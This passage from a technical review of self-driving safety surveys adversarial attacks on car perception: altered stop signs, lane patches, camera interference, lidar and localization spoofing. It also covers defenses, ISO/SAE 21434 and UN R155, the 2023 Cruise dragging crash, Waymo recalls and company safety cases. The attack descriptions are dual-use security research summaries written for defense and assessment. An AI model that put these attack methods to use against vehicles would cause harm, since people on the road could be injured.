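The attack never worked in 28 of the combinations. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent when the original researchers transferred their attacks between academic networks. One of the three attacks had previously worked on an unidentified commercial car but failed on all four cars tested here.

The remaining two combinations worked every time, both against stop signs on the same car model. One used an attack with a reported transfer rate of only 18.9 percent. A low average across the industry is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable a particular model is, and a carmaker has to test its own models.

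Wang and colleagues think part of the explanation is how the cars store detected signs. They displayed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. A tracker typically keeps an object for at most three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

To hide a sign from a car that remembers the signs it detects, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. If an attack has a 90 percent chance of working at each of ten independent moments, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50 to 90 percent succeeded at most 6.6 percent of the time once memory was taken into account, even when the attacker knew the network. Memory makes it easier to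 create a false sign, because a single detection is enough. If an attack has only a 10 percent chance of making a false sign appear at each of ten independent moments, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. The one car without it resisted every attack, while the car that failed had it.

The tests have other limits. The researchers drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop parking lot on sunny afternoons, and judged success by the sign shown on the driver's display. None of the cars had an automated driving system. Three repetitions are also very few. If an attack fails all three times, its true success rate could still be as high as 63 percent at 95 percent confidence.

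### Lanes, camera signals and lidar

Lane markings are another target. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Sato and colleagues showed that patterned patches on the road surface can make a lane-centering system leave its lane before a driver has time to react. The 2026 paper argues for tests on real hardware in which the car responds to its own perception, because an attack that succeeds against one component often fails to affect the whole vehicle.

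End-to-end models have no separate object list that could be checked for a missing sign or car. *Off the Rails* (2026) attacked several such models on recorded drives from the NAVSIM dataset. The planned paths had a collision rate of 13.6 percent when the attack used the same patch in every image, and 38.4 percent when it could change the pixels of each image separately. Changing the pixels requires access to the digital image, which secure boot and authentication are meant to prevent. The patch was designed for the physical world, but its test was also a calculation on recordings.

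An attacker can also interfere with a camera's signal, for example by acoustic or electromagnetic means. *AD²* (2026) found that disturbing only some frames made end-to-end models drive considerably worse. The test ran in the CARLA simulator, where the car's reactions affected what it saw next.

Lidar attacks have affected real sensors, but under tight practical constraints. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), electromagnetic interference hid objects from a moving vehicle's lidar with a success rate above 80 percent. The attacker had to stay within 4 meters, and the vehicle drove at less than 10 km/h for safety. Laser-based attacks can work from more than 30 meters away but need much more precise aim.

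Other researchers have attacked localization, the part of the system that compares lidar scans with a map to find the car's position. In real-world experiments, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) caused position errors of at least 4.2 meters with three common algorithms. That is more than the width of a typical lane, so a car could plan a path that would be safe from its estimated position but not from its real one. Such attacks often failed in surroundings with many distinctive features, because false points have less effect among many real ones. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) varied the false signals over time and achieved much higher success rates in such places, including urban areas.

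### Simple sabotage and fleet-wide weakness

There is a good case for treating these attacks as a minor risk. Anyone who wants to cause a crash at an intersection can steal the stop sign or cover it with a bag, which affects human drivers and every make of car. Someone who can follow a robotaxi at a distance of 4 meters can also ram it. These methods require no knowledge of neural networks and are more reliable than an attack that fails in 28 cases out of 30.

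The counterargument is that copies of the same network share the same weakness. A strange sticker that makes one car miss a sign will probably do the same to every car with identical cameras and software, whereas human drivers will react to it in slightly different ways. Wood and colleagues write that attacks should be "exceptionally difficult to scale" to many vehicles at once. A pattern can also stay in place for longer than a bag, because passersby may take it for graffiti and leave it there. A city can replace a stolen sign the same day, but a carmaker may need to retrain and validate a network before it can correct the weakness.

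Attacks that use altered signs are harder to scale than software attacks. Someone who breaks into a carmaker's update server could reach every car remotely, but somebody has to put up each altered sign by hand, and it affects only the vulnerable cars that pass it.

On present evidence, simple sabotage probably accounts for more of the physical danger than adversarial stickers do, and a developer could reasonably spend more on protecting its update server than on defending against stickers. The fleet argument still matters because anyone can copy a working pattern once it becomes public, so the number of attacks so far is a poor guide to the number next year. A safety case that lists adversarial signs as "never observed in 100 million kilometers" therefore does not show that the risk is small. It needs evidence that the car withstands such signs, or still behaves safely when it misses one.

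### What defenses cost

Comparing sensors works best against attacks that affect only one of them. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a camera does not affect lidar pulses. But only a camera can read the number on a speed limit sign, so lidar cannot check that reading. Developers also have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it in traffic by fooling just one. If it has two sensors and brakes only when both report an obstacle, fooling one can hide a real obstacle. With three sensors and a majority vote, the attacker has to fool two to cause false braking or hide an obstacle, but the car needs three independent sensors that can detect each kind of object.

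Redundancy is valuable in ordinary driving because sensor errors have low correlation. That low correlation does not carry over to attacks, because an attacker can deliberately target two sensors that almost never fail together by chance.

A map can list permanent stop signs, so the car stops even if its camera doesn't detect them. The map needs constant maintenance, and the car needs a rule for signs that workers have removed since the last update. A map also doesn't include pedestrians, and it helps only if the car can determine its own location.

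For localization, Nagata and colleagues propose comparing the lidar position with the car's own motion sensors, which outside signals of this kind do not reach. They report that this detects the attacks accurately and reduces the position error. Wood and colleagues explain a limit of such sensors: small errors in measured acceleration grow with the square of time when the software converts them into position. With an assumed error of 0.05 m/s², the position is off by

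½ × 0.05 × 13² = 4.2 meters

after 13 seconds. If the check relied on acceleration alone, the sensors' own drift would by then be as large as the error in *SLAMSpoof*. The comparison is therefore strong against sudden jumps and weaker against slow shifts.

Detectors for manipulated images, such as the one in *AD²*, share the drawbacks of other runtime monitors, and an attacker who knows about the detector can also try to evade both it and the network it protects. The tests in *AD²* assume that attackers do not know about the detector. The paper describes evading both networks as difficult in practice because of background noise, but leaves the question to future work, along with tests in real time and on real cars. It also leaves open what the car should do after an alarm, though it suggests switching to a backup controller.

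Adversarial training includes attacked examples in the training data. At each step, an algorithm searches for the change to an image that most increases the loss, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss. The search makes training several times slower, and the trained network is often less accurate on ordinary images. In an influential experiment with small photographs that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, accuracy under a strong attack rose from a few percent to about 46 percent, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2 to 87.3 percent, which means the network made more than twice as many mistakes on them. Street-scene detectors may lose more or less accuracy than this, but if they miss ordinary pedestrians even slightly more often, the developer is increasing a frequent danger to reduce a rare one.

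The protection may also be narrow. *Off the Rails* describes a model that its developers had trained with altered images. The model withstood printed patches fairly well, with its driving score falling 10.2 percent, but remained highly vulnerable to digital changes. A developer who reported only the first result would make the model seem more robust than it is.

### What ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 require

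ISO/SAE 21434, published in its final form in 2021, requires manufacturers and suppliers to manage cybersecurity from the first concept to the end of support. Its central method is threat analysis and risk assessment. Engineers identify what needs protection, describe how someone could attack it, rate the possible damage and rate how feasible the attack is. They derive a risk value from the two ratings and decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

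Engineers can apply this method to a stop sign with a sticker. The damage could be severe. The feasibility rating can take into account the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment. That rating needs experiments on the finished car, because in tests by Wang and colleagues two of the altered stop signs worked every time on one car model and never on the other model that recognizes stop signs. The standard prescribes no such experiment and gives no success rate above which an attack is unacceptable.

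UN Regulation 155 is legally binding in the countries that apply it, and in the European Union it has covered all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its cybersecurity management system, and then type approval for each kind of vehicle. To get approval, it must assess the risks to the vehicle exhaustively, reduce them and test whether its measures work. It must also monitor attacks in the field and report to the authority at least once a year.

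It is open to interpretation whether the regulation covers an input that breaks no software. It defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign does not directly threaten a component. However, the regulation also lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects as a threat, with the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The matching countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorized access, which does not help with a sign on a public street that anyone can access. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could ask for evidence on altered signs or false lidar signals, but the regulation does not specify what evidence would be enough.

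Manufacturers have a duty to monitor attacks, but they can miss attacks on perception. If a car's camera misses an altered stop sign, the car records a roadside without a sign and logs no intrusion or fault. The manufacturer will not know that there was an attack to report unless it compares such drives with a map or reviews the images.

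## Failures found after release

Some scenarios that nobody thought to include in a test plan turn up only once the cars are in service. Wood and colleagues therefore make field monitoring the third step of testing. They "highly" recommend it in their chapter on testing and call it obligatory in their conclusion, because no amount of testing can guarantee absolute safety.

A released fleet encounters rare situations much sooner than test cars do. Suppose a hazardous situation arises once in 10 million miles (16 million km). A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would encounter it about once every five and a half months. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's does, would encounter it every two and a half weeks, with no safety driver on board. Because exposure to a flaw grows with every car added, Wood and colleagues want companies to be able to respond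 quickly across the whole fleet.

### From an event to a new release

The white paper describes field operation as a loop. Suppose an Urban Pilot brakes late for a person carrying a mattress:

1. The car's monitors, a passenger or a bystander reports the late braking.
2. Engineers trace it to an element. Every piece of hardware and software has a unique identifier, so they can tell which detector and which map the car was using.
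3. They change the data or the software, for instance by adding people with large loads to the training set and retraining the detector.
4. They retest what the change touches. They test the detector on its own first, and repeat tests of the whole car only for factors that affect the whole car. If they don't know how far the change reaches, they run a few tests and choose further ones from the results.
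5. They add the mattress scene to a permanent collection of simulated and recorded scenarios that every later release has to handle. This is regression testing, which guards against changes that make the car worse at something it used to do well.
6. They run the new software on cars in traffic without letting it steer or brake, while the old software drives. Engineers call this shadow operation.
7. They release the new software. If it proves unsafe, they reissue the previous version under a new version number.

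Step 4 keeps the loop manageable, but only if engineers know what a change affects. As in reprocessing, the new software does not influence what happens next. Wood and colleagues consider this the hardest part of the method and suggest using simulation or recorded data to fill the gap.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco next to a human-driven Nissan. On the far side of the intersection, a woman was crossing against the signal. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then started moving again and dragged her about 6 meters.

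Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and released a redacted version of the analysis (Cruise, 2024). The ADS had tracked the woman as a pedestrian for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the ADS predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the ADS classified and tracked her only intermittently. It braked a quarter of a second before impact because it detected occupied space ahead, without identifying what occupied it.

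Investigators differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Yet Exponent also calculated that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before contact, a point more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) adds that the car more than doubled its speed while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would clear the lane in time. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California rule that drivers must slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

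The second movement had different causes. The ADS chose its response to an impact based on where it had last tracked the object it hit. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidars, which could detect only a raised leg pointing toward the next lane, so the ADS recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so it started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

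A side camera recorded the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the ADS briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only after one wheel's rotation no longer matched that of the others. Without that mismatch, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 meters.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so this was a problem with the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). The perception system had misjudged the woman's location, the map contained an error, and a planning rule allowed the car to move after it had hit someone. Adding more object classes would not have prevented the dragging, because the automated driving system treats anything it hits, other than a vehicle or large object, as a vulnerable road user.

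Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds and saw what had happened, but the car was already moving. The company's crisis team took more than six hours to establish that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise then failed to point this out in its first meetings with regulators, and on October 24 California suspended its driverless permits.

In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise recalled the collision detection software of 950 vehicles. After three weeks of reviewing past drives and running simulations, it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise stated that with the updated software, the car in the original collision would have stayed where it was. The recall covered only behavior after a collision, whereas NHTSA, the American road safety agency, was also looking into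 reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

Test driving would be unlikely to expose a hazard this rare. If it occurs once in 100 million miles, test cars would have to drive 69 million miles to have even a 50 percent chance of encountering it. Engineers can, however, write down "the car moves while a person is underneath it" without having seen it happen. That hazard would naturally go in the linking argument, at the top of the chain from perception errors to harm. A simple rule could then have covered it, such as Koopman's recommendation that the car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear.

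It is uncertain whether anyone at Cruise had listed this hazard. Exponent's assignment excluded the company's safety processes. Koopman reports that employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing tracking a pedestrian through such a collision.

### Six Waymo recalls

Waymo owns its robotaxis, so its recalls involve no visits to a workshop. The company usually reports a defect to NHTSA after it has already updated the cars. The table lists six recalls, with dates and vehicle numbers from Waymo's reports:

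| Situation | Vehicles | First reported event | Location of the fault | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed at an angle | 444 | December 11, 2023 | Prediction | January 12, 2024 |
| Utility pole in an alley | 672 | May 21, 2024 | Perception and map | June 6, 2024 |
| Gates and chains | 1,212 | December 4, 2022 | Detection or response | December 26, 2024 |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | Prediction, with an effect on planning | November 17, 2025 |
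| Flooded roads | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | Response to detected water | Restrictions from April 20; final fix still in development on May 6, 2026 |
| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | April 11, 2026 | Recognition, priorities in planning, or both | June 29, 2026 |

In the first case, two cars running the same software made the same error. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's motion and hit it. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo began installing new software nine days after that, which is quick for a software release but too late to prevent the second collision.

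Engineers might have included vehicles towed at an angle in their scenario list. Earlier in 2023, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* had described wrong predictions for articulated vehicles, which also have two connected parts that move differently. There is no record of whether Waymo had tested vehicles towed at an angle.

The car's perception system would probably have passed a detection test on the utility pole. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for the crash: the pole stood within the road and in the car's intended path, the map showed no hard edge around it, nothing else nearby would have made the car keep away, and the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. Recall and precision do not measure the accuracy of such a score, so the linking argument should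 have identified underestimated damage as a dangerous kind of perception error.

Verification should have caught the problem with the map, because Waymo's specifications already required a hard edge there. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024) asks how peer review, simulation and road testing missed the low score. It suggests that the car could have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and hit the pole only because it was pulling over beside it. The white paper's six layers describe a car's surroundings, so engineers who build equivalence classes from them also have to vary the car's maneuvers.

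On a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit, an unoccupied Waymo car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) attributes this to a weakness on "higher speed roadways", where the cars might slow but not stop. More images of floods would not have solved that problem, because the car had already detected the water. Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads more likely to flood. An ODD analysis should have produced this restriction before release, unless the planner could be relied on to stop.

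Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with barriers such as gates and chains between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. According to Waymo, its internal processes had identified the problem, and engineers were already working on updates when NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024. The scenario therefore stayed in Area 2 of the SOTIF grid (known and hazardous) for months while the cars kept driving, which raises the question of how long a company may keep driving with a known weakness.

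Waymo attributes these collisions to how its ADS detected or responded to the barriers, but doesn't say how many involved each problem. This isn't enough information to tell whether the class list, the dataset or the planner was at fault. The last collision happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still rolling out the new software, and the company doesn't say which version that car was running. It claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

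### School buses and the reach of a software change

Drivers must stop and wait when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to pick up or drop off children. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some of its cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. An older software feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. The ADS then sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, and drove past the bus to get out of its way.

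This is a regression in the strict sense, and it shows the danger of step 4 in the loop. The error arose from combining the new prediction software with a planning feature that nobody had changed, so engineers who tested only the prediction software could have found it better than the old version. A regression test of the complete software at a stopped school bus would have had a good chance of revealing the error. Waymo does not mention whether it ran such a test.

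Shadow operation would also have suited this case. With the old software in control, the car would have remained stopped while the new software planned to drive on, and engineers could have searched for such disagreements. The first known event came within about a week of the broad rollout in mid-September, so a short trial on the whole fleet might have been enough to reveal the fault. Waymo doesn't say in its account whether it ran one.

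Waymo found the first event through field monitoring, identified the cause in October and distributed a fix between November 5 and 17. By then its cars had received 12 citations for illegally passing school buses. Waymo says that no collisions occurred and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a statement from Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, who pointed to the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that its "behavior should be better" around school buses.

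### Repeat events after a fix

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 cases of Waymo cars passing its stopped buses. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five of these cases happened after Waymo wrote to the district on November 5 about its software updates. Waymo didn't finish the rollout until November 17, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the new software.

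That cannot explain the incident on January 12, 2026, because by then all the affected cars had been running the new software for eight weeks. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and queried remote assistance about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

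On this account, the November fix may well have worked, because the car stopped and requested help, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer. A developer who relies on remote staff when perception is uncertain therefore has to measure how often they answer correctly and include that rate in the linking argument. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause.

Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, so the school district could count violations by Waymo vehicles without the company's help. Outsiders have no such record of most perception errors that cause no crash, so the developer has to find them in its own recordings.

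The freeway recall is a clearer example of a first repair that was too narrow. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures, including better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo blames a failure to recognize the zone, too much emphasis on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

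These were two versions of one problem, and solving the first did not solve the second. A developer who adds only the recorded event to its regression tests can prevent an exact repeat and still miss a different arrangement of signs and cones. Construction sites were a foreseeable hazard, since Wood and colleagues had included them in the ODD of their Highway Pilot in 2019. The dataset and the scenario tests should have covered many such arrangements before the cars drove on freeways without a driver. Waymo doesn't describe its tests, so readers can't tell whether the tests left out these layouts or included them without revealing the problem.

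After the May events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again and spent about a month on a broader repair. The new software is better at recognizing construction zones and gives them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one.

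## How company safety cases treat perception

Recall reports describe what went wrong on the road but seldom what the company had tested beforehand, so outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish about their safety cases. According to Cieslik and colleagues, developers were reluctant to share their safety cases until Aurora, an American company that builds automated trucks, released an outline of its own. Waymo has since explained its approach in two long papers, and Mobileye and NVIDIA have described the architectures they offer to carmakers.

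### Waymo's three layers of hazard

Waymo outlined its safety methods in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues explained how the company uses those methods to build a safety case for its robotaxi service in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). They call it "a methods paper, not a results paper", so it doesn't contain the case itself. The safety case's top-level goal is the absence of unreasonable risk.

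The paper divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the platform's design, such as a blind spot caused by sensor placement. Behavioral hazards come from how the car drives, for instance if it gets too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards arise elsewhere in running a fleet, and include badly secured cargo and intruders in a vehicle.

Perception has no layer of its own. The hazard is architectural if no sensor points at a child beside the front wheel, and behavioral if the sensors record the child but the network fails to detect her.

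Each known hazard has a causal chain from triggering condition to harm, much as in ISO 21448, but here the triggers also include faults, misuse and malicious attacks. A sticker on a stop sign is therefore a trigger, just as a low sun is, whereas the 2019 white paper assigns attacks to a separate discipline.

For behavioral hazards, Favarò and colleagues sort their acceptance criteria along five dimensions:

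- how severe the harm could be
- whether the robotaxi starts a conflict or responds to one
- whether the criterion concerns obeying the law, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the ADS is fully working or degraded
- whether the criterion judges single events or totals

Excluding severity, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. Waymo's collision avoidance tests cover conflicts other road users start while the ADS is fully working. Other methods have to cover the rest, such as a conflict the robotaxi starts while one of its sensors is dirty. The scheme helps expose such gaps, but it doesn't help much with assessing perception, because an assessor could confirm that all 24 combinations are covered without seeing a single detection rate.

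### Twelve criteria for a release

Before a release, Waymo reviews the software and hardware against twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, made public:

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazard analyses down to component level, and the requirements that follow from them |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much damage it could do |
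| Verification and validation | Test results for each requirement, and the risk from requirements that have not passed |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts started by others, compared with a reference model such as an attentive human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving |
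| Rules of the road | Compliance in test scenarios and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Scenarios that could injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behavior |
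| Field safety | Problems that emerge in service, with the option of suspending it |

None of the twelve criteria is specific to perception. Favarò and colleagues wrote them to apply to any technology or architecture, so a company could also use them for an end-to-end model. If a detector is poor at detecting people who carry mattresses, a hazard analysis could list this as a functional insufficiency, and engineers could attach a detection requirement to it. If they don't, the company has to find the weakness through late braking in a simulated conflict or a close call that reviewers pick out.

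The paper gives no targets. Its authors expect industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks after settling which metrics to use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

At the company, the owner of each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board doesn't add up a score, because Favarò and colleagues consider a fully quantitative total of all risks unachievable at present. No criterion automatically blocks a release, though Favarò and colleagues say single events have blocked releases in the past. An outsider therefore can't tell how poor the results for pedestrians would have to be to block a release despite good results elsewhere.

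The board also decides how widely to release. It can phase the rollout, exclude conditions such as denser fog, or cap the fleet's mileage. As an invented example, suppose reviewers can't rule out a flaw that seriously injures someone once every 5 million miles. If the first phase ends after 500,000 miles, the chance of such an injury in that phase is at most about 10 percent. The cap limits the harm from an undiscovered perception error but doesn't make the error easier to find.

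Waymo handles unfamiliar situations partly by tracking how quickly it discovers new kinds of high-injury scenario. A falling rate is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about perception errors, because many of them produce no event to classify. Favarò and colleagues assign the separate criterion for attacks to the architectural layer alone. That suits a break-in through the car's software better than an altered road sign, whose effects appear only in how the car drives.

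Waymo's safety case team works separately from the people who are responsible for the methods, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them are internal to Waymo. Outsiders have examined Waymo's results, mainly its crash statistics, more than its safety argument. In a filing with a California regulator, Waymo reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an amendment to its deployment permit on 21 November 2025. The approval covers where and with which vehicles Waymo may operate, but it does not include a public assessment of the safety case.

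### One branch of Aurora's framework

Aurora claims that its vehicles "are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and supports this claim with five principles: the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, fail-safe when something breaks, and resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company improves continuously and is trustworthy.

电子技术应用's *Aurora自动驾驶安全案例框架* (2021), an article in a Chinese trade magazine, reproduces many of the claims below these principles in their English wording. The branch to perception runs like this, slightly shortened:

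- **G1:** The vehicle is acceptably safe during nominal operation.
- **G1.2:** It performs acceptably in the defined ODD.
- **G1.2.3:** Its subsystems perform acceptably in the defined ODD.
- **G1.2.3.1:** Perception performs acceptably in the defined ODD.

Four claims support the last one: that the sensors provide acceptably correct, complete and current data, that the design of the perception systems is "suitably robust", that their performance suits the ODD, and that the machine learning performs acceptably there. The claim about machine learning recurs word for word under prediction and motion planning.

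Salay and colleagues objected that the framework's claims stay at a high level and do not reach individual components. That is slightly too harsh because the framework does name perception, but that part of it contains no measurable claim. A truck traveling at 105 km/h that reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 121 meters to stop, so a testable claim would give the probability of detecting a stationary object in the lane when it is still at least that far ahead. Elsewhere, the framework requires an analysis that justifies the thresholds in all safety requirements. Aurora presumably has such numbers, but its published claims don't include them.

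Aurora deliberately kept the claims in its safety case framework general. Beuse and Lieu (2023) explain in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* that the framework sets out what the argument must achieve and lets engineers decide how, because specific wording could become outdated and invalidate the argument. Aurora's *An Overview of the Safety Case Framework* (2021) states that companies should address safety at the level of the whole enterprise, "not a product, component, or subsystem level".

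A good detector is no use if technicians mount its camera at the wrong angle, which is why the framework includes claims about maintenance and training. But a claim that perception is "suitable" doesn't set a pass mark, and neither did the white paper.

Aurora selects the claims that apply to each use. If a human operator is on board, the safety case includes claims about hiring and training that person. The case for driverless operation replaces these with others, such as the claim that the truck can perform a minimal risk maneuver after a fault.

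Aurora says its safety case contains hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. When it introduced the framework, it explained that the evidence may include test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments. Aurora (2022) describes its cameras, radar and lidar in the proficiency chapter of a public safety report. Aurora says in *Guiding the Industry* that it has closed safety cases for several releases with no human behind the wheel.

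Corner cases fall under the proficiency principle, and most of the cybersecurity claims fall under resilience. External review comes under trustworthiness, so Aurora, at least, treats it as part of the argument. Beuse and Lieu think every developer should share its safety case openly, but they oppose making safety cases mandatory because companies might then write them to satisfy a checklist. Waymo, by contrast, proposed in 2021 that regulators begin by having developers certify their own detailed safety cases. Neither arrangement alone would let an independent engineer examine the detector's test results.

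### Which comes first, the argument or the evidence

Aurora and Waymo also built their arguments in different orders. Aurora published its claims first and develops evidence for each. Waymo already had a framework of methods and wrote its safety case to document that framework and then test whether it is sound.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) recommends starting the safety argument with the first design concept and developing it alongside the system. If engineers collect evidence first, they tend to build the argument around whatever they have. For perception, a team with years of mAP results might choose a claim that mAP can support, although mAP doesn't show which misses are dangerous. Waymo reduces this bias by separating authors from method owners, but evidence will still be missing if nobody planned the tests for it.

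BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is a useful comparison because it is so limited. It drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks elsewhere, and is similar to the Traffic Jam Pilot in the white paper that BMW helped write. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the framework BMW used to develop and release the system. It states that its examples sacrifice some realism, particularly in the numbers, to make the method clear. Readers can therefore learn how BMW derives a requirement, but they cannot assume the figures are the car's.

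### Mobileye and NVIDIA

Mobileye claims that a camera subsystem and a radar-lidar subsystem will rarely miss the same object, which is the most specific claim about perception that any of the four companies makes. In 2024 it described a way of combining subsystems whose answers are not simply yes or no. A primary subsystem produces an answer, such as the course of a lane, and a guardian subsystem checks whether that answer is acceptable. If it isn't, the car uses the answer of a third subsystem, the fallback.

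A wrong result requires at least two failures. For example, the primary may be wrong and the guardian may fail to notice, or the guardian may correctly reject the primary's answer and the fallback may also be wrong. If each subsystem fails once in 10,000 cases, independently of the others, the combination fails about

3 × 0.0001² = 1 time in 33 million.

This extends majority voting to outputs such as paths and lane shapes, but it depends on independence just as Mobileye's earlier argument does.

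Other organizations have drawn on Mobileye's driving rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, more than on its perception claims. Cieslik and colleagues note that the IEEE 2846 standard reflects the rules' safety-envelope ideas, and that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built its own model on those ideas.

NVIDIA supplies chips, software and development tools to many carmakers, so other companies can build their safety cases on its published architecture. In 2019 it proposed the Safety Force Field, which assigns each road user a safety procedure, such as braking in its lane, and calculates the space that user would sweep through if it started the procedure now. The car must act before its space overlaps with another user's. Like Mobileye's rules, the calculation takes the positions of the road users as given. In 2023, Cieslik and colleagues still placed the method in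 the concept phase.

More recently, NVIDIA has built a system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in which a learned end-to-end model drives while a conventional software stack runs in parallel as a safeguard. A human driver still supervises, so the system is not yet an ADS.

In January 2025, NVIDIA announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had certified its cybersecurity engineering processes to ISO/SAE 21434, and that TÜV Rheinland had assessed its driving software against UN safety requirements for complex electronic systems. These assessments provide independent scrutiny that a company's own white paper can't, but certifying a process doesn't establish how often a network misses a pedestrian. NVIDIA also runs an accredited inspection laboratory, but it examines products that partners build on NVIDIA's platform.

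| | Claim about perception | Public evidence | Unfamiliar inputs and attacks | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waymo** | None specific to perception in the release criteria | Methods, crash statistics and recall reports, without release targets | Tracks newly discovered high-injury scenarios; separate cybersecurity criterion | Studies of crash outcomes; state permits; internal review of the safety case |
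| **Aurora** | Perception performs acceptably in the ODD | Upper levels of the claims and a general safety report | Corner cases under "proficient"; cybersecurity mostly under "resilient" | External review is part of the "trustworthy" principle |
| **Mobileye** | Two subsystems rarely miss the same object | Design papers and proofs about driving rules | Different sensor types; independence does not hold against a targeted attack | Driving rules reflected in IEEE 2846 |
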